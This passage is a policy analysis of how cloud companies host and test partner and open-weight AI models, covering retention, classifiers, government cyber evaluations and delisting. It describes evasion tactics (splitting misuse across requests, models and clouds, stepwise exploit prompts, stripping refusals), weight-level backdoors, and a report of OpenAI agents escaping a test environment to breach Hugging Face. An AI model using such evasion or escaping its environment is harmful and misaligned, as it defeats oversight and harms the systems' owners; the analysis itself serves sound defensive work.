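Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, argued in detail against the June setting. He said that customers paid for Bedrock because it was a neutral intermediary between them and the developers, and that without this neutrality it was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

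Farris also complained that AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the data went. AWS wrote that the data left its boundary, while Anthropic wrote on its support page that the data stayed in AWS. He thought both accounts could be true if the data was kept in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

He also criticized the launch. AWS gave security teams no notice, and anyone with the right key could change the setting for a whole account with a single command. AWS published the commands for switching on data sharing before it published the rule administrators needed to block it. AWS could have avoided these failures by releasing the controls weeks earlier, which would not have weakened any safeguard.

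Legal problems worried regulated companies most. Once Anthropic could read their data, they had to add Anthropic to their contracts and privacy records. InfoQ quoted a user with health data who had the necessary agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and a German user who called the rule a "deal breaker". Farris said the US CLOUD Act, which can compel American companies to hand over data, would now apply to prompts held by Anthropic.

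The switch to AWS review removes most of the contractual problem but leaves the CLOUD Act problem, because Amazon is also an American company. Customers had that exposure before June, but AWS has more to hand over if it stores 30 days of conversations.

Anthropic answered the critics in early September, when it released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had developed with more than 100 customers and the three cloud companies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company has never trained on business customers' data without permission. It also defends retention, arguing that detection requires data "correlated across time and accounts".

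Under EFS, a customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. They send any warning straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

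This should work well against a thief with stolen credentials or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch both. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, since the warning then goes to the suspect. Anthropic reduces this risk by deciding who is eligible. It is less clear how the system would connect two customers' traffic when each holds its own records, although Anthropic gave connecting activity across accounts as a reason for keeping data.

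Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention. AWS says that on Bedrock this arrangement covers internal use and runs until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, but neither AWS nor Anthropic keeps the records needed to find a pattern over several weeks. In June, Anthropic considered this gap too risky for everyone, but it has now in effect accepted it for trusted customers.

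### OpenAI's models on Bedrock and Azure

OpenAI's frontier models came to Bedrock in 2026. A limited preview opened on 28 April, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed in June, and GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, according to Amazon (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on 8 September, and customers can use it without agreeing to share data with OpenAI.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened a single HTML file.

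Amazon and Microsoft both sell Astra to ordinary customers. Microsoft first offered it to members of its Limited Access Program on 3 September, the day of the model's release. It did not say whether it started small because of safety or computing capacity. Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that by 14 September the company had retitled the announcement to say the model was generally available. Neither cloud company's launch text mentions the Critical rating or reports that the company itself tested Astra for dangerous abilities.

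Ordinary customers do not get all the capabilities on which Astra's rating was based. OpenAI first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. In August, Amazon was already offering eligible Bedrock customers two Daybreak models from the GPT-5.6 generation, and its own security teams were using them to find and fix flaws.

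OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November and also rates it Critical. On 24 November, Amazon's list of OpenAI launches on Bedrock still ended with the first Astra. It is unclear whether either cloud offers the newer model.

AWS keeps less OpenAI traffic than Claude traffic. It stores all Fable traffic, but for Astra and OpenAI's other closed models it stores only requests that a classifier has flagged. It keeps those requests for up to 30 days and searches them automatically, and its documentation mentions no human review. Each developer sets its own terms and Amazon has no common rule for dangerous models, so a customer of a model rated Critical leaves fewer records on Bedrock than a customer of Fable 5.

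OpenAI also built a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the monitor covers all tool use in "our external deployment of Astra". It is unclear whether this includes Azure and Bedrock. If it includes Bedrock, the monitor has to run inside AWS's systems, since AWS does not send customers' data to OpenAI.

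On Azure, Microsoft adds its own content filters, access controls and monitoring tools. At Astra's launch, Microsoft told customers that these "do not eliminate risk" and that each organisation was responsible for choosing suitable measures. It repeated OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date, but did not say who would run OpenAI's classifiers and monitor on Azure.

### The Deployment Safety Board

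Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint procedure for such decisions. Microsoft (2023) wrote in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit that the two companies had together defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review by their Deployment Safety Board before its first release or "downstream deployment". The review included finding out what the model could do. They set up the process in 2021, two years before METR proposed capability-threshold frameworks, and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

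For a distributor, this procedure went further than anything in Microsoft's current framework, because the thresholds explicitly applied to a partner's models and Microsoft took part in the review. But it depended on Microsoft waiting for the result. A New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

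Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same episode when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not pose a huge risk but the company needed to set strong precedents. Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so nothing technical stopped it from going ahead.

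It is unclear whether the board still exists. Neither OpenAI's *Path to Astra* nor Microsoft's launch post mentions a joint review, even though a model rated Critical would be an obvious case for one. A board with only these two members would also have no say over Bedrock, where OpenAI now sells the same model.

### What a distributor can mitigate

The arrangements for Claude and GPT indicate which safeguards a cloud company can operate when it hosts a partner's model.

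| Layer | Who controls it | What it can take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | The current conversation, and any risk label attached to the account |
| Developer's classifiers | Developer trains them; cloud company may have to run them | Mostly one request or conversation |
| Platform filters | Cloud company, and often the customer | One request and its answer |
| Customer checks | Developer for restricted models; cloud company for its own accounts | Who the customer is and what the model is for |
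| Monitoring | Whoever holds the stored traffic | Everything stored for that platform |
| Account suspension | Each company on its own platform | Findings from the other layers |

Normally, only the developer can train a model to refuse requests, and better training can make a large difference. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests when an account looks risky. When another company distributes the model on its cloud, that company knows the account's history, so this safeguard works properly only if it assesses the account and passes on the result.

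Classifiers need similar cooperation. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used some classifiers that read a model's activations. These have to run alongside the model, so if a cloud company hosts the weights, they run on its hardware. The developer decides what the classifiers should catch, but the distributor has to install and update them.

Without anyone's help, a cloud company can build a filter that targets weapons or cyberattacks and apply it to every model it hosts. Microsoft's usual filters don't target either. Such a filter would block some legitimate work, as Anthropic's classifiers do, but it would also protect customers of developers with weak safeguards, which the Covered Model rules cannot do.

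Distributors can also check customers. Anthropic approves the customers who use Mythos, and OpenAI and AWS both handle enquiries about enrolment in Daybreak. A cloud company already knows who pays for an account, and it may know a good deal about what its business customers do. It could reserve a model for verified organisations even if the developer would sell it to anyone.

Monitoring depends on what the company stores. Suppose an attacker splits a job into 20 harmless-looking requests, and a classifier has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags none is about 36%. In that case, under the present rules, AWS would have no record of the job if the attacker used Astra, but would have all 20 requests if the attacker used Fable 5.2.

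When AWS finds misuse, it can ask the customer to explain and can suspend their access to one model or to all of Bedrock. Suspension is a stronger sanction than a refusal because the attacker can't get around it by rephrasing the request, though they can still open an account elsewhere.

### Misuse spread over several models and clouds

A cloud company can see misuse that spans several developers' models, which no single developer can. If an attacker on Bedrock uses Claude to find a flaw and GPT to write the exploit, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sees both steps. Amazon could, but only if it kept records of both. In June, when one of Fable 5's classifiers declined a request and the customer sent it to Opus 4.8 instead, AWS applied Opus 4.8's rules and did not keep the response. An investigator would have had the blocked request but not Opus 4.8's answer.

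No company can see all the use of a model that is offered on several clouds. Anthropic handles the stored data on its own platform and on Claude Platform on AWS, and probably on Foundry, where it also runs the service. It says that data from Bedrock stays in AWS and data from Google's platform stays with Google. If an attacker divides 300 variations of a jailbreak equally between Anthropic, Amazon and Google, each company sees only 100, so a system that raises an alarm at 200 would miss the attack at all three.

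Under the June setting, Anthropic could have combined Bedrock's traffic with its own. AWS's change made Bedrock more private and this kind of attack harder to detect. The companies could recover some of the lost visibility without sharing conversations. For models it hosts and sells by the amount of text, Microsoft does not share prompts or outputs with the developer, but it may share customers' contact details and usage volumes, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. Microsoft shares this information so that developers can contact their customers, but it could also help a developer notice that a customer it has suspended is buying the same model from Microsoft.

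## Open-weight models in cloud catalogues

Anthropic can set conditions for Amazon and Microsoft because it controls the weights of its models. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights. It can't retrain, filter or recall the copies others have downloaded, so whoever runs the model decides which safeguards to put around it. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to many open-weight models that other companies trained. They could test these models for dangerous abilities without anyone's permission, but neither appears to have published a threshold evaluation of one.

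### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Microsoft added it to its catalogues a few days later (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*). Microsoft's announcement, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, mentioned "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated tests of the model's behaviour, but gave no results and did not name the harms tested for. Microsoft's usual optional content filter covered R1 on Azure but could not cover the smaller versions the company promised customers for their own PCs.

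Amazon listed R1 in the same month, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025). In March, it added a version that AWS runs for customers. Amazon recommended its Guardrails filter for this version but left customers to set it up, and presented it as protection against hallucinations, not misuse.

Both catalogues have grown since. Amazon added 18 open-weight models in December 2025, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) lists six more added in February 2026, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, which the Chinese company Z.ai trained. Microsoft has sold Kimi K2 Thinking directly since December 2025, and its price list also includes DeepSeek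 V4 Pro and V4 Flash.

New models now reach cloud catalogues quickly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that customers could use it on Microsoft Foundry by 30 July through Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others. Microsoft had taken 82 days to open Grok 4 to all its customers.

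On 5 November, Microsoft added the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to its catalogue (Microsoft, 2026). It advised customers to compare the model's quality and cost on their own tasks, but mentioned no safety test. Since Microsoft reviews the models it sells directly, it may have reviewed this one without publishing the result. Within a week, it was also offering the model through Fireworks for about 10% less (Microsoft, 2026). A filter on only one listing would achieve little, because customers could switch to the other without leaving the catalogue.

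Moonshot keeps a commercial tie to some hosts even though it has no technical control. When Kimi K3 reached Bedrock in September, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that Amazon would share the revenue with Moonshot and that Moonshot was negotiating similar deals with other overseas cloud companies. In those negotiations, a cloud company could ask for Moonshot's own safety tests, which it can't get from the weights.

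### What government testers found

Much of the public evidence on these models comes from the US government's testing centre, CAISI, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both have concentrated on cyberattacks.

| Model and test date | Result | Closed models on the same test | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | An estimated 32% of difficult hacking challenges | GPT-5.5: 71% | No published result |
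| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 39% of the same set of challenges | GPT-5.5: 71%; Claude Opus 4.8: 48% | Refused most openly malicious requests, but none of 10 exploit tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Step 17 of 32, on average, in a simulated network attack | Most capable US models: step 28.5 | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own figures showed it matching models that were two months old. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it chose its benchmarks in advance and included private ones, which a developer can't train for. A distributor that relied on DeepSeek's scores would have overestimated the model. For GLM-5.2, a distributor would have had no developer results on cyberattacks or safeguards, because Z.ai published none.

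The most worrying result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and included a route deliberately built in for the attacker.

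Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the stronger closed models.

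CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined safeguards more closely. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI had it develop exploits step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the grades do not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. These evaluations therefore do not establish whether any of the three models crosses Microsoft's or Amazon's weapons thresholds.

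CAISI described its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, but it did not test a version with the refusals removed. It ran the model on its own servers and warned that versions hosted by cloud companies might behave differently. A distributor could test both a version without refusals and the version it hosts.

These results also go out of date quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, and UK AISI later found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than any model in the table. When Amazon compared models for the launch of Ergo, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE to GPT-6 Astra's 71.2, although Astra was far ahead on scientific computing. Coding scores don't measure hacking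 ability, but these are reason enough not to assume that K3.1 Pro is as limited as K3.

### Scanning for malware, backdoors and tampering

Microsoft runs one set of checks on prominent open-weight models. Before release, it scans what it calls its "highest-visibility models" and notes the scan on their model cards, according to its *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* (March 2025).

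Microsoft first looks for malicious code in the model's files. Some file formats for weights can hold instructions that run when software loads the file, so a downloaded model could infect the computer. Microsoft also looks for security flaws, both known and new, and for backdoors, such as hidden code that connects to an outside network. Finally, it checks the model's layers and tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights, for signs of tampering or corruption. For R1, experts also read the source code and tried to attack the model. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect everything.

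Microsoft also hosts R1 itself, so a customer who uses the model on Foundry does not send data to DeepSeek.

These checks protect the customer and the platform from a bad model. A capability threshold is meant to protect other people, whom the customer might use the model to attack. Kimi K3 could pass all four scans and still be able to break into a company's network, because that ability comes from its ordinary weights and not from malicious code that a scan could find.

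The scans may not even catch every threat to the customer. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. That behaviour would be in the weights from the start, so a scan would find no tampering and no suspicious program in the files.

Microsoft reassured customers in 2025 that models are "just software" and no better than other software at breaking out of the virtual machines they run in. That is true of a file of weights, but it is less reassuring about a model that works as an agent, with tools and the skill to find software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Testing models for hacking ability would therefore also help Microsoft protect its own platform.

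### What withholding achieves

If a distributor did find that an open-weight model was dangerous, it could refuse to list it. A simple formula gives the effect:

misuse prevented = share of misuse passing through the distributor × fraction of refused users who do not go elsewhere

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a model's misuse passes through one cloud company and that 20% of the users it turns away give up. Delisting the model then prevents 30% × 20% = 6% of the misuse. Another 24% moves to other hosts or to the users' own machines, and the remaining 70% never involved the company.

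Determined attackers lower the second figure, because they can download the weights once and keep them, or open an account with another host. They might not have to change cloud company, since AWS publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on machines rented from it. If only 2% of refused users gave up, delisting would prevent 0.6% of the misuse.

The result also depends on whether the formula weights users equally or by the harm they would cause. Suppose skilled attackers would cause 90% of the harm and 2% of them give up when turned away, while everyone else would cause 10% and 40% of them give up. The harm-weighted average is then 5.8%, so a company with a 30% share prevents about 1.7% of the harm, even if most of the people it turns away are amateurs.

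The cost of running the largest models raises the second figure. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, the weights alone fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 processors, which few amateurs can afford or manage. To use a hosted model, they need only an account. The British and American testers allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attack on the simulated network. At Microsoft's prices for K3.1 Pro, that many tokens cost from $23 if all are repeated input to $1,150 if all are output.

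But people who can't afford to run the model themselves can still use a competing host, so how much misuse a refusal prevents depends heavily on what other hosts do. If several companies that together carried 80% of the misuse all refused to host the model, and half of the users they turned away then gave up, they would prevent 40% of the misuse. These figures are also invented, but the share of misuse covered and the share of users who give up do both rise when hosts act together.

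The marginal risk of a listing is the risk it adds once the model's weights are public. This can be very small even if the model greatly increases what attackers can do. A listing probably adds the most risk in the first days after release, when few other companies can run the model. Each host can also argue that its listing makes no difference because others offer the same model. Each may be right, even though the hosts together provide most of the easy access.

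The developer has a better opportunity to withhold a model because it can do so before publishing the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights because of the cyber risk. Baptista and Chen reported that the company had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. The screening and monitoring systems run outside the model, so another host has to build its own.

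People also disagree about how much risk such a model adds. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's failure to run code on any of the 41 targets as a sign that the alarm may be exaggerated. Brockman's warning should be treated with some caution because OpenAI competes with open models, but a test of Kimi K3 is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, a later model.

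### Delisting or safeguards

One conclusion from the formula is that delisting is mostly symbolic, because the weights remain public and the most dangerous users are the least likely to give up. Legitimate customers also lose a useful model. Delisting can even make misuse harder to detect if it drives attackers from a host that keeps records to one that doesn't.

The same facts can also support the opposite conclusion, that the host of an open-weight model has more responsibility than the host of Claude, where Anthropic's own safeguards also apply. Since the developer can no longer do anything about downloaded copies, the host is the only party left that can filter requests, monitor accounts or refuse a customer.

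The two conclusions are compatible, because the first is about refusing to list a model and the second is about how to run it once it is listed. But the formula also applies to filters, because an attacker whom a filter repeatedly blocks can move to another host, just as after a delisting. Monitoring is less vulnerable to this, because an attacker may not notice it and the host can still investigate or report the account later. For a single host, listing a model with a targeted filter and good monitoring is usually better than delisting it. Delisting makes more sense in the first weeks after a release, if the other large hosts also refuse the model.

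Neither company seems to require a filter aimed at weapons or cyberattacks for open-weight models today.

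## Whether cloud companies should run their own threshold tests

In each of the six cases below, the cloud company could stop selling the model on its own platform. The sixth column of the table shows who could withdraw it everywhere.

| Case | Who tested | What they tested | When | Access | Who could withdraw it everywhere | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier on Bedrock | Amazon, Nemesys and METR | Threshold abilities | 2025, for the release decision | Full for Amazon | Amazon | Amazon released it |
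| Grok 4 on Azure | Microsoft | Harmful content and jailbreaks | After xAI's release, before Azure's | As host | xAI | An 82-day delay and a warning |
| Claude Fable 5 on Azure | Anthropic; no published Microsoft test | Abilities and safeguards | Before release | Full for Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft sold it on request |
| Claude Fable 5 on AWS | Amazon | Safeguards | Days after release | The model as sold | Anthropic | A government order and a 19-day shutdown |
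| GPT-6 Astra on Azure and Bedrock | OpenAI | Abilities and safeguards | By release | Full for OpenAI | OpenAI | A Critical rating; both clouds sold it |
| Kimi K3 on Azure and Bedrock | UK AISI and CAISI | Hacking ability | July 2026 | Open weights | Nobody | Both clouds sold it |

Someone tested the model in all six cases, but no cloud company published a threshold result for a partner model. Microsoft and Amazon tested how partner models behaved with customers. Microsoft tested Grok 4 before opening it to everyone, so it could have delayed wider access in response to the result. Amazon tested Fable 5 after customers already had it, and only Anthropic could repair the model.

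### The case for testing partner models

Hardly anyone has publicly debated whether cloud companies should run threshold tests on partner models, because most of the discussion is about developers and governments. But the companies' own documents contain several points in favour of running them.

A second tester can catch problems the developer missed or did not want to find, since the developer decides how hard to test its own model and benefits from a good result. The developer's results may also be impossible to compare with anyone else's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a refusal test with several thousand prompts in six languages, but the prompts are internal to xAI, so nobody else can try them on Claude or GPT. Microsoft can run the same evaluation on every model it sells directly. One version of Microsoft's card for Grok 4.20 only repeated a finding about Grok 4.1, but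 another, *grok-4-20-reasoning*, reports that Grok 4.20 itself was "less safe" than the other models.

A cloud company's own tests could catch weaknesses that the developer's tests miss. Suppose the developer's tests miss a given weakness 20% of the time and the cloud company's cruder tests miss it 50% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 10% of the time. But their mistakes may not be independent, since testers who use the same public benchmarks tend to miss the same things. A cloud company also earns money from each sale, which gives it a conflict of interest that a tester with nothing to sell doesn't have.

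Cloud companies also know their own platforms better than the developer does. Microsoft writes in its transparency report that risk increasingly depends on how models, tools and permissions are combined, and that tests of individual models are less effective at finding problems in those combinations. It was writing about AI agents in general, but the point applies to partner models on Foundry, where customers can connect a model to tools and give it long-term memory. The cloud company can also tell an established hospital from a new account. This is a strong argument for testing what the platform adds, but a weaker one for repeating the developer's biology tests, because the model's knowledge of biology is the same on every platform.

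Microsoft already has an AI Red Team, which carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and over the past year the company worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These teams also have other work. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and its published case studies cover only its own models. But only a few partner models a year are near the frontier, so a shortage of staff is a poor reason to test none of them.

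The last argument is that a company that profits from a dangerous product has a responsibility to know what it is selling, especially if customers choose the product because they trust the seller. Amazon has said that the labs should do the testing, and Anthropic wants legal rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", which would also leave the main duty with whoever trains the model. Sellers do usually rely on the manufacturer's tests. But Anthropic also says it wants its safety partners to help find major jailbreaks before attackers do, and a cloud company with a red team is well placed to do that.

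### The objections and the replies

Separate tests would duplicate a lot of work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of six companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and found slight variations on one core threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. If these three cloud companies each ran an uplift study as large as Amazon's for Nova 2.0 Lite whenever a new Claude model came out, they would together recruit almost 2,400 people for each model to answer much the same question that Anthropic had already asked.

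Supporters can reply that the differences between companies' thresholds matter. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, Anthropic's 2025 threshold used online resources from 2023, and Amazon uses whatever is public now. As public tools improve, a model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's. The companies also require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help without an agreed definition of these words. A developer's verdict may therefore not show whether a model crosses the distributor's threshold. But the distributor could often find out by applying its own threshold to the developer's data, which costs much less than a new study. The objection to repeating tests is convincing for uplift studies, but much less so for automated benchmarks and attacks on safeguards, which are cheap to repeat.

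Cloud companies also have worse access than developers, which rules out a proper test for some thresholds. In Google's framework, a model reaches one threshold if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. Google can check its own research records for this, but a cloud company selling another developer's model has no such records.

When Microsoft brings in outside experts to evaluate its own models under its framework, it sometimes gives them API access and sometimes has them review tests that its staff have run. If those methods are useful to outsiders, they should also be useful to Microsoft in evaluating a partner's models. The results would still be better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

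Time is another problem, because a careful assessment takes weeks and AWS sold Fable 5 from the day of its release. A cloud company that waits can lose customers without protecting many people. When Microsoft opened Grok 4 to everyone, xAI and Oracle were already selling it, according to *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* (Tom's Hardware). Managers may also shorten the tests to meet a launch date. Çıtak (2025) wrote in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had sped up the testing and deployment of DeepSeek R1.

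The developer could address this by sharing the model earlier. One precedent is the Deployment Safety Board, for which Microsoft and OpenAI staff jointly prepared detailed records of risks and tests before a release, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). Amazon and Microsoft also had Mythos two months before Fable 5 went on sale, though without the safeguards that Anthropic later built for Fable 5. The developer and the cloud company can agree on early access in their contract, so this objection is easier to overcome than the others.

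A harder problem is that the large cloud companies compete with the developers whose models they would test. *Alexa, Cancel the Future*, a commentary on the June shutdown, argues that "the incentives warp" once a red-team report can stop a rival's launch. *Investor and Informant* also notes that the export controls did not restrict the competing models on Amazon's Bedrock. A developer might also decline to give a competitor a version of its model that does not refuse requests, or an account of the model's weaknesses.

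More testers also mean more false alarms. If three cloud companies each had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14%. That would be tolerable if a false alarm led only to another review, but in June one report contributed to a worldwide shutdown. Herrera and Nolan reported that, according to Anthropic, if the government withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks across the industry, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

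A cloud company could reduce the suspicion by publishing its method in advance, running the same tests on its own models and having a neutral body reproduce any serious finding. Those steps would also help if people suspected an investor such as Amazon of hiding a bad result.

Finally, a second test could make it less clear who is responsible. The developer and the cloud company might each be less careful if they expected the other to catch their mistakes, and customers might take a listing as certification that the model is safe. But responsibility is already unclear. Microsoft warns that Grok 4.20 may produce kinds of harm that its content filter does not cover, then tells customers to run their own evaluations, though most of them know less about the model than Microsoft or xAI. Putting each party's duties in writing would help more than deciding not to test.

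### Google's framework and the models on its cloud

Google also sells Claude through its cloud, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains no promise to test partner models. It sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its glossary defines frontier models as ones whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". The word "other" implies that these models are Google's own, and the description of the assessment process refers throughout to risks from "our models".

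Google's other reviews don't clearly cover partner models such as Claude. Its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) describes launch reviews for frontier models, which a forum at Google DeepMind approves, and for applications built with them. Claude on Google's cloud is neither a Google DeepMind model nor an application built with one. None of the three hyperscalers has clearly promised to run threshold tests on partner models it sells unchanged, although Microsoft's wording is somewhat ambiguous.

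Google's framework uses other companies' models as a basis for comparison. When Google decides whether one of its models is safe enough to release, it may consider whether a non-Google model has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards. If so, Google's release is less likely to add much risk.

Suppose Google's cloud sells a partner model that has reached the weapons level and has weak safeguards. Under the framework, Google could cite that model as a reason why releasing its own model, Gemini, adds little risk, without having to do anything about the partner model. There is no sign that Google has done this. But to use the rule at all, Google has to judge how dangerous other companies' models are and how well their safeguards work. A distributor's threshold test would involve much of the same work, so Google would struggle to argue that such judgements are impossible.

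The framework also contains a good argument for common standards among distributors, although Google doesn't apply it to them. Google writes that its safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A cloud company that hosts models from a dozen developers could set a minimum level of protection for all of them. It would need to check that each model met that minimum, and Google would probably have to let others check too. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

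### Relying on the developer's results

The easiest alternative is for the cloud company to read the developer's results and decide whether to sell the model. This would have been enough to identify the most dangerous models in the table, Astra and Fable 5, because OpenAI and Anthropic had announced the models' hacking abilities.

A cloud company that relied only on developers' published results would have missed the bypass that Amazon found and Anthropic had not, as well as how Grok compared with other models. Published results can also change. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and expected Anthropic to update the public version, so a distributor that read only the first version could have relied on outdated text.

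Developers also use the word "threshold" for different things. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes xAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That threshold measures refusals, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's concern what a model can do, so a cloud company that compared the results would be comparing safeguards with abilities.

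The same comparison found no published safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so the DeepSeek and Z.ai models in cloud catalogues may have no published threshold results.

### A shared outside evaluator

One evaluator could test a model once for all the platforms that sell it. This would avoid most of the duplication, and an evaluator that sells no models has fewer conflicts of interest. It can also get better access than a competitor would. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models produce before they answer. METR was studying whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, so the results don't cover what a cloud customer could do with a model. But the report does show that four competitors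 were willing to give the same outside evaluator access to their models.

Developers have since given outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors. Both companies can require some redactions, so a cloud company may see less than the evaluators did.

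Outside evaluators found a lot in the six cases. METR noticed that filters had been on during some of Amazon's Nova tests. UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3's hacking ability, and UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 before Amazon did. No public evidence shows that any of them had found the method Amazon used. Several teams with different ideas are better than one at finding attacks on safeguards, so a cloud company's red team would still be useful alongside a shared evaluator.

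Early testing by a government also does little good if nobody has agreed what to do with the results. Anthropic had told the US government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object, a source close to the company told Axios. Three days after the release, the government restricted the model. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order. He later wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald. CAISI may find it hard to look neutral in a dispute between its own department and Anthropic.

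*Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States should require government review of every frontier model before its public release, under a process that is predictable and treats companies equally. It warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models reach the market. If such a process worked, cloud companies would have much less reason to run threshold tests on closed models. But the government would review the model as the developer submitted it, and a cloud company may sell that model with different filters, tools and records.

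### A narrow test of what the platform changes

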